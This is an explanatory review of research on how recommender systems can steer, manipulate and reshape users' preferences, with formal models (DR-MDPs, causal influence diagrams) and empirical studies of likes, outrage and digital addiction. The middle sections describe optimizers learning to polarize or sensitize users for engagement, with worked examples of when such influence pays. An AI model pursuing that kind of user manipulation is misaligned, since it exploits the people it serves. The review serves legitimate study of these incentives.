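In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners cooperated 95% of the time. When a planner replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the planner defected while getting the learner to keep cooperating. The planner's payoff rose from about 0.10 to 0.21. In a game with two naive learners, a planner that shared their goals raised everyone's average payoff from 0.16 to 0.24. A planner with opposite goals cut the learners' average from 0.15 to 0.08.

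The opportunity arises because the woman's learned values change slowly. Suppose she has learned a value of 1 for her feed and 0.3 for her book. The feed then fills up with advertisements, so an evening with it is worth only 0.25, less than the book. With *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 5, she still picks the feed 74% of the time after ten such evenings, and her learned value for it doesn't fall below the book's until the twenty-sixth. A planner with an accurate estimate of her learning rate could run the advertisements for three weeks and then improve the feed just before she gave up on it. With a wrong estimate, it might improve the feed too late and lose her, or improve it earlier than necessary.

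Mathematicians have more general results for *no-regret* learners, which do about as well in the long run as if they had made the best single choice every time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions an optimizer that knows the game can always get essentially the leader's payoff from such a learner. The optimizer repeatedly plays the leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply. A learner that kept choosing any other reply would build up regret.

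The optimizer can sometimes do better than that. Many common no-regret methods favor whichever option has earned the most in total so far. The running totals therefore predict the learner's next choice, and the optimizer can steer them much as the planner steers *Q*. Deng and colleagues show that in some games where the learner has three or more options, the optimizer earns more in total this way than it would by getting the leader's payoff every round.

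A stricter kind of learner, with no *swap regret*, prevents this extra gain. An ordinary no-regret learner does as well as the best single choice over the whole year. A no-swap-regret learner also does as well as it would have done by replacing any one choice with another every time it made that choice. For a person, this would mean looking back only at the evenings she spent on the feed and considering whether something else would have been better, which an average over the year can hide.

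These proofs assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, drop that assumption and find that steering is impossible in general. For any method the optimizer might use, there is some no-regret learner whose behavior hides its payoffs well enough to keep the optimizer from getting the leader's payoff. Steering is possible if the optimizer knows enough about how the learner updates. For example, if the learner has two options and always shifts toward the better one, the optimizer can experiment, infer the payoffs from the shifts, and then commit to a strategy. An app with a good model of how a user learns wouldn't need to know her tastes in advance.

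### When a user can steer the algorithm

The learner in all of these games makes one kind of decision, but a viewer makes at least two. She decides whether to start a clip and then, less deliberately, how long to stay. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models both decisions. In the model, the viewer uses deliberate thought, which psychologists call system 2, to decide whether to engage with a recommendation, and impulse, or system 1, determines how long she stays.

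One of Shirali's examples is a woman who opens a music app for calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and she keeps listening when the app plays them. The app maximizes listening time. It starts with an estimate of how many users are like her and how many would rather hear the singer, and updates it each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation. She moves first by deciding how often she will accept each kind of music, and the app responds with whatever should produce the most listening.

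Suppose tempting songs hold her for 10 minutes and calm ones for 4. If she accepts everything, the app earns 10 minutes from a tempting recommendation and 4 from a calm one, so it has no reason to play calm music. She cannot control the 10 minutes, but she can control how often she accepts. If she accepts tempting songs with probability *f* and calm ones always, the app earns more from her with calm music only when

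$$10f < 4 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f < 0.4$$

She must therefore accept tempting songs less than 40% of the time. Accepting half would feel like restraint, but the app would still gain 5 minutes per recommendation.

The app doesn't know at first which kind of user she is, so the outcome also depends on other users. If enough of them are like her, the app plays calm music from the start, and she only needs to keep her acceptance rate below some limit, which is at most 40%. If most users would rather hear the singer, the app starts with the singer, and she has to refuse outright to show that she is different.

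Refusing costs her something, because she does enjoy the tempting songs. Let a calm recommendation be worth *r(b)* to her and a tempting one *r(a)*, and let *γ* be her discount factor from one recommendation to the next. If she accepts, she gets *r(a)* now and every time after. If she refuses, she gets nothing now and *r(b)* every time after. Refusing is better when

$$\frac{\gamma\, r(b)}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(a)}{1-\gamma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

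1/(1 − *γ*) is roughly how many recommendations ahead she plans, and the right-hand side is Shirali's critical horizon. If calm music is worth 1 and tempting music 0.8, the critical horizon is 5. She gives up 0.8 now and gains 0.2 on each later recommendation, so she needs four later recommendations to break even. If tempting music is worth 0.5, the horizon is only 2, and if it is worth 0.95, the horizon is 20.

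A user who plans far enough ahead takes a fixed loss once and then gets what she wants. A user who doesn't plan that far accepts every recommendation, and her losses grow with each one. Both users lead the game, so leading does not ensure that a user gets what she wants.

Shirali says the burden on users could be substantial, and letting them show disinterest with a small effort, such as an extra click, would reduce it. But a user has to plan furthest ahead when the two kinds of music are almost equally good, and then she loses little on each recommendation by giving in. Planning five songs ahead also doesn't sound hard, though it may be harder at the end of a late shift, when a person gives less weight to the future and each song seems like a separate decision. The model also assumes that the user knows how much she values each kind of music and that the app knows how users like her behave.

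### Users who act on their theories of the algorithm

There is good evidence that people try to steer their feeds. For *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed TikTok users through an online labor marketplace, and nearly 60% said they deliberately shape what the app shows them. One respondent liked "animal videos and comedy more to get off the darker content." Another avoided following hikers so that TikTok wouldn't detect an interest in hiking. People who do online tasks for pay may think about algorithms more than most users, so the share could be lower among TikTok users in general.

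In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analyzed the behavior of 657 people, who each listened for two five-minute sessions. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so only the instructions differed. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest neither. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end.

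People who believed the algorithm tracked likes gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed it tracked listening time. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to give the algorithm more information.

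Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that doesn't explain why those told about listening time gave fewer likes than those told nothing, since their instructions didn't mention likes. The theory that people were acting strategically also predicts that the promise of recommendations would strengthen the effect of knowing what the algorithm tracked, but Cen and colleagues found no strong sign that it did.

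The experiment also slightly supports Shirali's division between deciding and staying. Telling people that listening time mattered did not significantly change their average listening time, and it only weakly increased the variation between songs. People may find it easier to send a message through likes than through listening time. Nobody measured whether the participants' efforts would have improved their recommendations, and making an effort for ten minutes for a promised reward is much easier than keeping it up for months.

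Such behavior makes responses harder to interpret. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) criticizes the usual assumption that a reaction depends only on the content and not on the algorithm that chose it. A user may heart a video they disliked in order to see more from the person who posted it, and an optimizer that treats the heart as evidence of liking will misjudge what the user likes. If a company switches from optimizing likes to optimizing viewing time, its old data may also no longer predict what users do.

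Users can make themselves worse off by acting strategically, even when the platform shares their goals. In the model of Haupt and colleagues, the platform first commits to a rule for turning early viewing into later recommendations. If that rule treats early viewing as sincere, users exaggerate how much they differ from other groups. People with minority tastes watch niche videos they don't enjoy and skip popular ones they would have liked, because they fear their feeds will fill up with popular content.

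### When interests move during the game

Most of these games treat what the person wants as fixed. The planner in the simulations changes what a learner expects from an action but never what the action is worth to it, and Shirali holds a user's interests constant within a session. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, by Agarwal and Brown, is a partial exception because it lets a person's choices depend on past use of the platform as well as on fixed preferences. The addiction models suggest at least two ways changing interests would weaken a user's position.

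Impulse might affect whether people engage as well as for how long. Suppose the music listener chooses by softmax with *β* = 5, and a tempting song has a learned value of 0.5 while skipping it is worth 0.6 to her. She accepts 38% of tempting songs, just under the limit of 40%. If a cue such as the singer's picture then raises her *κ* to 1.5, the song's pull rises to 0.75 and she accepts 68%. The app goes back to the singer, although the listener's opinion of the songs hasn't changed. If hearing the singer's songs also raises *κ*, each one she accepts makes her more likely to accept the next.

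Her rewards could change too. If months of listening raise the worth of tempting songs from 0.8 to 0.95, her critical horizon rises from 5 recommendations to 20, so foresight that once protected her no longer does. If their worth passes 1, the model classifies her as a user whose interests match the app's, and her measured loss is zero. Yet she has lost every working session to the singer by the standards she had when she first opened the app. An optimizer whose objective rewards that change has an influence incentive, which a model with fixed interests cannot represent.

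## When changing a person's wants pays off for the optimizer

In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that when reinforcement learning trains a feed on clicks, it changes the state of the world to raise the reward, and that in this case the state of the world is your brain. It therefore "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable", so that the feed can send you things you are sure to click on. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) quotes the remark and formalizes part of it mathematically.

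Russell's remark combines three claims: feeds change what people want, their objectives reward such changes, and training finds policies that produce them. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. The feed that showed a woman only cooking clips strengthened her taste for cooking, although its method did not account for that effect. An objective can also reward a change that training never discovers.

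### Reading an incentive off a diagram

Carey and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. In their diagram of a social media feed, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is the number of clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions.

A system can have a *control incentive* on a variable only if a causal path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. A feed can therefore have a control incentive on user opinion only if its posts influence users' opinions and the changed opinions affect its reward. A feed that maximizes clicks meets both conditions. For example, it might get more clicks by making users emotional if emotional users are easier to predict. Designers can do little about the first condition, as Carey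 and colleagues point out, but they can change the objective.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define such an incentive by comparing two expected rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U\mid \mathbf{pa}\,]$$

*U* is the reward, *X* is the variable in question, **pa** is what the system observes before it decides, and *π\** is a policy that maximizes expected reward. *U* with subscript *X_d* is the reward the system would get if it made its usual decision but *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. The incentive exists if the two sides differ for every optimal policy.

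Suppose a feed's best policy is to show a user political posts, which make her angry, and she clicks on 30% of them (the numbers here are invented). If she saw the same posts in the calmer mood that apolitical posts would have left her in, she would click on 20%. The difference is due entirely to her mood, so the feed has a control incentive on her mood. If she would click on 30% in either mood, the feed has no such incentive, however angry the posts make her.

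Engineers can check a diagram before they have any data, because they only need to know what affects what. But a diagram shows only where an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how strong one incentive is compared with another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes a control incentive, which concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable, from an intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy.

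A feed can have an incentive to change a person's opinions even if it can't observe them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The feed has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

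A correct diagram therefore needs a variable for interests that the record doesn't capture. Recommendations can change those interests, which affect later clicks, so the path from decision to reward runs through a variable the system doesn't observe. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign of the record would easily remove this path. They use the term *user tampering* for a policy that changes people's opinions or preferences to raise long-term engagement.

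### Preferences that change inside the model

To find out whether a change pays, one also needs to know how much it costs and how much it brings in. Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, provide a way to calculate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

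*S* is the set of situations in the outside world, and *A* is the set of actions the AI can take. *Θ* is the set of states the person's mind can be in. Each state *θ* covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and has its own reward function *R_θ*. The transition function *T* gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind, based on the current ones and the AI's action:

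$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

An ordinary decision process has a single reward function, so it is clear what the AI should maximize. In a DR-MDP, a person may evaluate the same action differently before and after a change, and the designer has to choose whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices. A recommender that adds up clicks makes one of them implicitly, because each click reflects the person's state of mind when they click:

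$$U = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

*H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. Carroll and colleagues call this objective *real-time reward*.

To say that the AI influenced someone, one also needs to know how they would have changed without it. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over sequences of states *θ*₀, *θ*₁ and so on when the AI does nothing at every step. Writing *ξ^θ* for such a sequence, an objective creates an influence incentive if

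$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal policy } \pi^*$$

where *π*_noop is the policy of doing nothing. If even one optimal policy leaves the person's development unchanged, there is no influence incentive.

This definition is broader than that of a control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose a company rewards its feed only for using little data per post. The feed shows only text, and its users come to enjoy reading. Every optimal policy changes their taste in this way, so the feed has an influence incentive. It has no control incentive on their taste for reading, because that taste doesn't affect the data used per post.

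"Doing nothing" is hard to define for a feed, since it could mean showing a blank screen, posts in chronological order, or the results of last year's algorithm. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default could change whether a policy counts as influence.

### When influence starts to pay

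In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, so the reward for the first showing is −100. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the reward for each later one is 100. If the reward for doing nothing is zero, then under real-time reward, influencing Bob totals −100 over one step, zero over two and 100 over three, so it beats doing nothing from the third step on.

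More generally, suppose that influence has a one-time cost *c* on the first step and brings in *g* more than doing nothing on every later step. It pays when

$$(H-1)\,g > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad H > 1 + \frac{c}{g}$$

With both numbers at 100, *H* must exceed 2. If the cost were 1,000, influence would pay from the twelfth step.

The calculation doesn't show whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. She resents the nudge when she is tired, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more nudges. Most people would probably judge the trainer less harshly than the feed that converted Bob.

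In another of their examples, influencing a person produces a higher total score, even though she would rather be left alone both before and after the influence changes her. Before the change, she gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Afterward, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Over ten steps, leaving her alone produces a total of 50. Influencing her nine times and then leaving her alone produces 185 (0 for the first step, 20 for each of the next eight, and 25 for the last). The total is higher because the changed person gives higher scores to everything. Comparing the totals makes sense only if scores from before and after the change are comparable, which Carroll and colleagues doubt.

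Their Theorem 1 extends the argument beyond single examples. It covers a finite DR-MDP with two states of mind, in which every action has a predictable result. The AI must be able to reach a situation in which it can cause the change, and the change must be permanent. The theorem compares long-run average rewards:

$$\bar r_{\text{after influence}} - \max \bar r_{\text{without influence}} > \epsilon$$

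Suppose that after a person's wants change, some policy earns an average real-time reward that exceeds the best average without the change by a positive margin *ε*. Then there is an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon, because the reward lost in bringing about the change is fixed, while the advantage grows with every step.

Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he recovers whenever the AI leaves him alone. The theorem also assumes that a reward in the distant future counts as much as one today. Many recommenders instead discount later signals by a factor *γ* per step. A one-time cost is then worth paying if

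$$\frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma} > c$$

The music feed described earlier has a discount factor of 0.9, so influencing the listener would increase its total discounted reward only if the reward it gave up at the start was less than nine times the reward it gained on each later step. Heavier discounting rules out more kinds of influence, however long the system runs.

### Why a short horizon is no guarantee

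A system that looks only one step ahead can still be unsafe, despite what these results might suggest. Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as a counterexample. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. Suppose an honest post has a 50% chance of a click and a clickbait post 70%, but after clickbait the chance falls to 30% for every later post. A feed that looks one post ahead picks clickbait. Over two posts, showing clickbait first yields 1.0 expected clicks, while showing an honest post and then clickbait yields 1.2. A feed that looks two posts ahead therefore shows an honest post, faces the same choice again, and puts off clickbait forever.

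YouTube tried optimizing over longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon also rewards influence that takes time to work. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which lengthening the horizon eliminates clickbait but makes it worthwhile to get users addicted.

Some kinds of influence increase the optimizer's total reward only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed case, influence yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone yields 1 on every step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Engineers who tested only a short and a very long horizon would miss this incentive.

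### Adding the addiction models

The DR-MDP leaves open how a person's state changes. The addiction models suggest two candidates, learned value *V* and the gain *κ* that multiplies it when a cue appears, so one can set

$$\theta_t = (V_t, \kappa_t)$$

The rest of this example is a derivation from the models, with invented numbers, and not a measured result.

Every evening a woman's phone buzzes, and she either opens a video app or reads a book worth 0.6 to her. Her chance of opening the app follows the softmax rule, with wanting in place of learned value:

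$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\kappa_t V_t - 0.6)}}$$

The app's sessions are also worth 0.6, *κ* is 1 and *β* is 5, so she opens it on half of the evenings. Each session lasts 40 minutes, for an average of 20 minutes per evening. The response signal is viewing time. "Doing nothing" means leaving the app as it is, so *V* and *κ* don't change.

One way to raise the future signal is to improve the sessions. Suppose better clips make a session worth 0.8, but she feels satisfied sooner and stops after 35 minutes. The change reduces viewing time by 2.5 minutes on the first evening. With *α* at 0.1, her learned value *V* then rises a little each time she opens the app. As *V* approaches 0.8, the share of evenings on which she opens the app rises toward 73%, and on the fifteenth evening total viewing time overtakes what it would have been with the old app.

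Another way is to keep the sessions the same and send unpredictable notifications. Suppose the notifications annoy her, which lowers the pull of every cue by 0.1, but also sensitize her, so that each evening *κ* moves 5% of the way from its current value to 1.5. On the first evening, her chance of opening the app drops to 38%. In the long run, the pull is 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she again opens the app on 73% of evenings. On the nineteenth evening, her total viewing time passes what it would have been with the old app.

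| | Better sessions | Sensitizing notifications |
|---|---|---|
| What changes in her | *V* rises from 0.6 toward 0.8 | *κ* rises from 1 toward 1.5 |
| Liking per session | Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | Stays at 0.6 |
| Change in total viewing time after 7 evenings | −9 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Change in total viewing time after 21 evenings | +20 minutes | +12 minutes |
| Long-run viewing time per evening (20 before) | 26 minutes | 29 minutes |

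A company would reject both changes after a one-week test and accept both after a three-week test. A longer test doesn't distinguish the change she enjoys from the one she doesn't, because the signal depends on *κ* multiplied by *V*, while how much she likes a change depends only on the sessions. The notifications even do better in the long run, because her sessions stay longer.

An observer who inferred her preferences from her visits would conclude in both cases that she had come to value the app more. Carroll and colleagues note that current reward-learning methods pick up people's biases, momentary urges and beliefs along with their preferences. They also doubt that a change in belief alone should count as a change in the reward function. By that standard, the rise in *V* might only reflect a correct belief that the app has improved.

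The two changes also differ in how long they last. If the app returned to its old sessions, her learned value would fall back toward 0.6 as she used it. Sensitization to drugs can last for years. If a screen could produce anything similar, the app could stop the annoying notifications and *κ* would stay at 1.5, so she would respond to ordinary ones on 82% of evenings. Sensitization therefore fits Theorem 1's assumption of a permanent change better than learned value does.

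Learned value can also rise when liking does not. For example, a viewer who learns more from pleasant surprises than from disappointments will learn to value an erratic feed more than a steady one, even if they like it no more.

The weakest part of the derivation is the rule by which *κ* grows. The model of wanting describes how *κ* affects a cue's pull but doesn't specify how much a screen can raise *κ*. In the example, the notifications benefit the optimizer only if *κ* can rise above about 1.17, because below that the annoyance outweighs the extra pull. If phones can't raise *κ* that far, the optimizer has no incentive to send notifications, whatever its horizon.

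### Whether training finds the policy

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes what an objective rewards from what a system learns. It calls an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would tend to find that behavior given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behavior is too hard to learn or another strategy performs better.

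One test of this used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current reward but takes a full point off the next one. The researchers set the program to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Any cooperation would mean that it had picked up an incentive to give up reward now for more later, which the researchers had meant to hide from it.

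Ordinary training almost always produced defection. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner still optimized only its current reward, but selection favored those whose earlier choices had raised their later rewards. An A/B test that keeps whichever version of an app has more returning users could select for long-term influence in the same way.

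The programs sometimes cooperated even without this selection. In three of five runs, a simple Q-learner that ignored all future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, its reward was usually higher because it had also cooperated the move before. The learner credited that increase to the current move instead.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed in which showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The feed's task was to predict clicks. Its accuracy could rise because it predicted better, because users became more predictable, or because hard-to-predict users left. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and more. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

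The experiment shows that a different training method can increase the drift while the measure of success stays the same. It doesn't show that real readers change this way, because the researchers built the drift into the simulation. The extra drift appeared only among feeds that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. Below that level, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the effect.

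The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans is closer to what Russell described, because its recommender was designed to plan ahead. They trained a standard Q-learning algorithm to recommend political content to simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them with its early recommendations. Content that matched their new views then succeeded more reliably. This is evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can find a policy of changing users' views when such a policy pays off, though the simulation was far smaller than a real platform and its users were built to be polarizable.

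A system that seems to choose one item at a time may in effect plan further ahead. In 2016 YouTube picked videos by their predicted effect on session length. Carroll and colleagues prove that repeatedly deploying such a system and retraining it on the results amounts to reinforcement learning. If its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that maximizes the long-term metric. It then optimizes only as far ahead as the longest period the company's metrics cover. A system that optimizes session length could therefore learn to keep people watching tonight, but it would not be rewarded for sensitizing them over three weeks.

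The proof assumes the environment stays the same between rounds of training. On real platforms, tastes and content change constantly, and engineers filter and reorder recommendations to add variety. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that researchers had not yet studied how much these conditions weaken a recommender's ability to influence its users.

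## Evidence from social media and video feeds

A feed can gain from changing its users only if they learn from what happens on it. Researchers have tested whether users learn mostly by studying people who post, because each post has a recorded time and number of likes. The likes come from other people, but the platform decides who sees each post, which limits how many likes it can get.

### Likes and the timing of posts

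A rat that can press a lever whenever it wants presses faster when food comes more often. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether people likewise post faster when likes come more often. In their model, posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. If *τ* is the time between two posts, the two costs add up to

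$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \bar{R}\,\tau$$

*C* is the person's sensitivity to effort, and *R̄* is the average rate of reward, which the person learns from prediction errors. The total is lowest when *τ* equals √(*C*/*R̄*), so someone whose reward rate quadruples should wait half as long.

Lindström and colleagues fitted the model to about a million posts by 4,168 people. Roughly half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where fewer people have a financial reason to post. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model explained the timing of posts better than a model in which likes made no difference. These users waited about 18% (eight hours) less between posts when their estimated reward rate was high than when it was low. On the forums, the difference was 8 to 18%. A 1% rise in the reward rate on Instagram went with a 0.34% shorter wait,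 somewhat less than the 0.5% that the square-root formula implies.

Something else could drive both likes and posting. For example, a gardener whose roses are in bloom has better pictures and more of them. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they received fewer likes, though the true effect could plausibly be from 2 to 20%. Participants thought the likes came from one another, but the experimenters set the numbers. Platforms can also influence the number of likes, though with less control, by deciding how many people see a post.

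Likes only partly explain when people post. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. The best-fitting models combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace whatever the response. They also fitted better than the model of Lindström and colleagues. People who posted more often relied slightly more on habit.

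"Habit" here means something close to the choice kernel described earlier. There was no devaluation test, which would have made likes worthless to see whether posting continued. A person who posts every Monday for work would also look habitual. About half of the users averaged roughly one like per post or fewer, so many had little reward to learn from.

Turner and colleagues also tested whether people learn faster from pleasant surprises than from disappointments, as the viewer of the erratic feed did. A model with two learning rates fitted best in their first sample, but a model with a single rate fitted best in the second, larger sample. They conclude that there is little evidence for this bias on Twitter.

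### Likes and outrage

Likes may also affect what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained a program to recognize moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger dragged off a United Airlines plane.

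When a user's outraged tweets drew twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed 2 to 3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. Feedback above the previous week's average, a positive prediction error, predicted more outrage in both groups. Feedback below that average predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. Brady and colleagues suggest that people notice likes more readily than missing ones. If so, this unequal learning may come more from the screen's design than from the person.

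They also ran two experiments with 240 people in all. Participants scrolled through a simulated Twitter feed and then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to get as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average. People who had just seen a mostly outraged feed favored the outraged tweet by about five to one on their first choice, before they had received any likes. Those who had seen a neutral feed favored the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups then shifted toward outrage as they received likes.

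People therefore learned partly from rewards and partly from watching others, and a ranking system affects both. Suppose that 5% of the people who see a tweet like it, whatever its tone. If the feed shows each of a user's neutral tweets to 100 people and each of her outraged ones to 200, she gets 5 likes on a neutral tweet and 10 on an outraged one. She could wrongly conclude from these likes that her readers prefer outrage. A system that promotes outrage to keep readers on the site could train writers to produce more of it, even though its objective contains nothing about writers.

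Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up over time. The learning rule suggests a limit, however, because ten likes no longer surprise a user who expects ten. Consistent with this, users who had been tweeting for longer reacted less to recent feedback. The study measured only the expression of outrage, so participants trying to collect likes may have learned what their audience wanted without getting any angrier.

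### Habit formation and self-control

Scrolling leaves no count of likes to study, so economists have looked at how much time people spend. Their standard model of addiction comes from Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who proposed in 1988 that past use of a good makes present use more appealing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, apply a version of it to smartphones. Past use builds up a stock *s*, which fades over time:

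$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here *x* is the amount of use in a period, and *ρ* is the share of the stock that survives to the next one. Leaving aside any effect on the future, the appeal of a little more use is

$$\xi_t - p_t + \zeta s_t - |\eta|\,x_t + \gamma$$

The basic appeal of the app is *ξ*, and *p* is its price. The term *ζs* is the extra appeal due to past use, while |*η*|*x* is the appeal lost as people get their fill. The last term, *γ*, is temptation, which makes an app seem more appealing in the moment than the person would have judged it in advance. Becker and Murphy's rational user has no *γ* and takes full account of how present use will affect later wants. Allcott and colleagues define digital addiction as the combination of habit formation (*ζs*) and self-control problems (*γ*).

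In spring 2020, researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then used a separate treatment to measure each of the two parts of addiction.

To measure habit formation, they offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. If past use had no effect on demand, use should have returned to the control group's level as soon as the payments ended.

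To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants the option of setting daily time limits, which most people could not override immediately. Of those given the option, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the end, without being paid to. Someone who always uses her phone as much as she planned to would have no reason to do this. Average use in the group offered limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

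The experiment also tested Becker and Murphy's assumption that people look ahead. Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. A fully forward-looking user would cut back at once, because less use now makes it easier to use less later. Participants correctly predicted that the bonus would have lasting effects, but they hardly acted on this. Their early reduction was an estimated 12% of what the model predicts for a forward-looking person, and may have been zero.

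Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits directly removed 22 of those minutes. The rest of the estimate comes from their model, in which using an app less today makes it less appealing tomorrow. As a rough illustration, suppose that every minute of regular daily use leads to another *h* minutes through habit. Removing 22 minutes a day would then reduce daily use by 22/(1 − *h*) minutes in the long run, which is 48 if *h* is 0.54.

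The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how the stock builds up and fades. The study also took place early in the pandemic, and the researchers had guided the volunteers through setting their limits. Most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried made the estimate larger, and *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications* (2026) still attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction. That figure is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that a third of users are addicted.

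Economists call any lasting effect of past use "habit formation", which covers several of the processes described earlier. Under the simple learning rule, an app's stored value doesn't fall while the app goes unused, but people who spent the saved hour on something else may have learned to value that activity more. A weakened habit in the psychological sense would also fit the results. Strong sensitization fits less well, because craving should then last or grow during a break, and average use did not rebound. But participants only cut back rather than abstaining, and a sensitized minority might not show up in the average.

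### Fitting the economic model to short videos

Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied the economic model to clips that people watch in one sitting. They used the records of 10,000 volunteers on a short-video app and of 1,411 users of Kuaishou, and fitted this equation:

$$\hat{p} = aC - \tfrac{1}{2}\,bC^2 + wCT$$

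*C* is the logarithm of the time spent on a clip, and *T* is a stock built up from earlier clips in the same session. The left-hand side estimates how much the viewer likes the clip by adding the predicted chance of a click to the fraction of the clip watched. If *w* is positive, earlier viewing makes present viewing more appealing, which Xu and colleagues interpret as addiction.

They found a positive *w* in both datasets and estimated that the appeal of watching rose for 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 minutes in the other before viewers grew tired. Shopping records from Taobao, a Chinese online store, showed almost no such rise. People who rarely watched short videos had a *w* close to zero, and moderate users had a higher *w* than the heaviest users.

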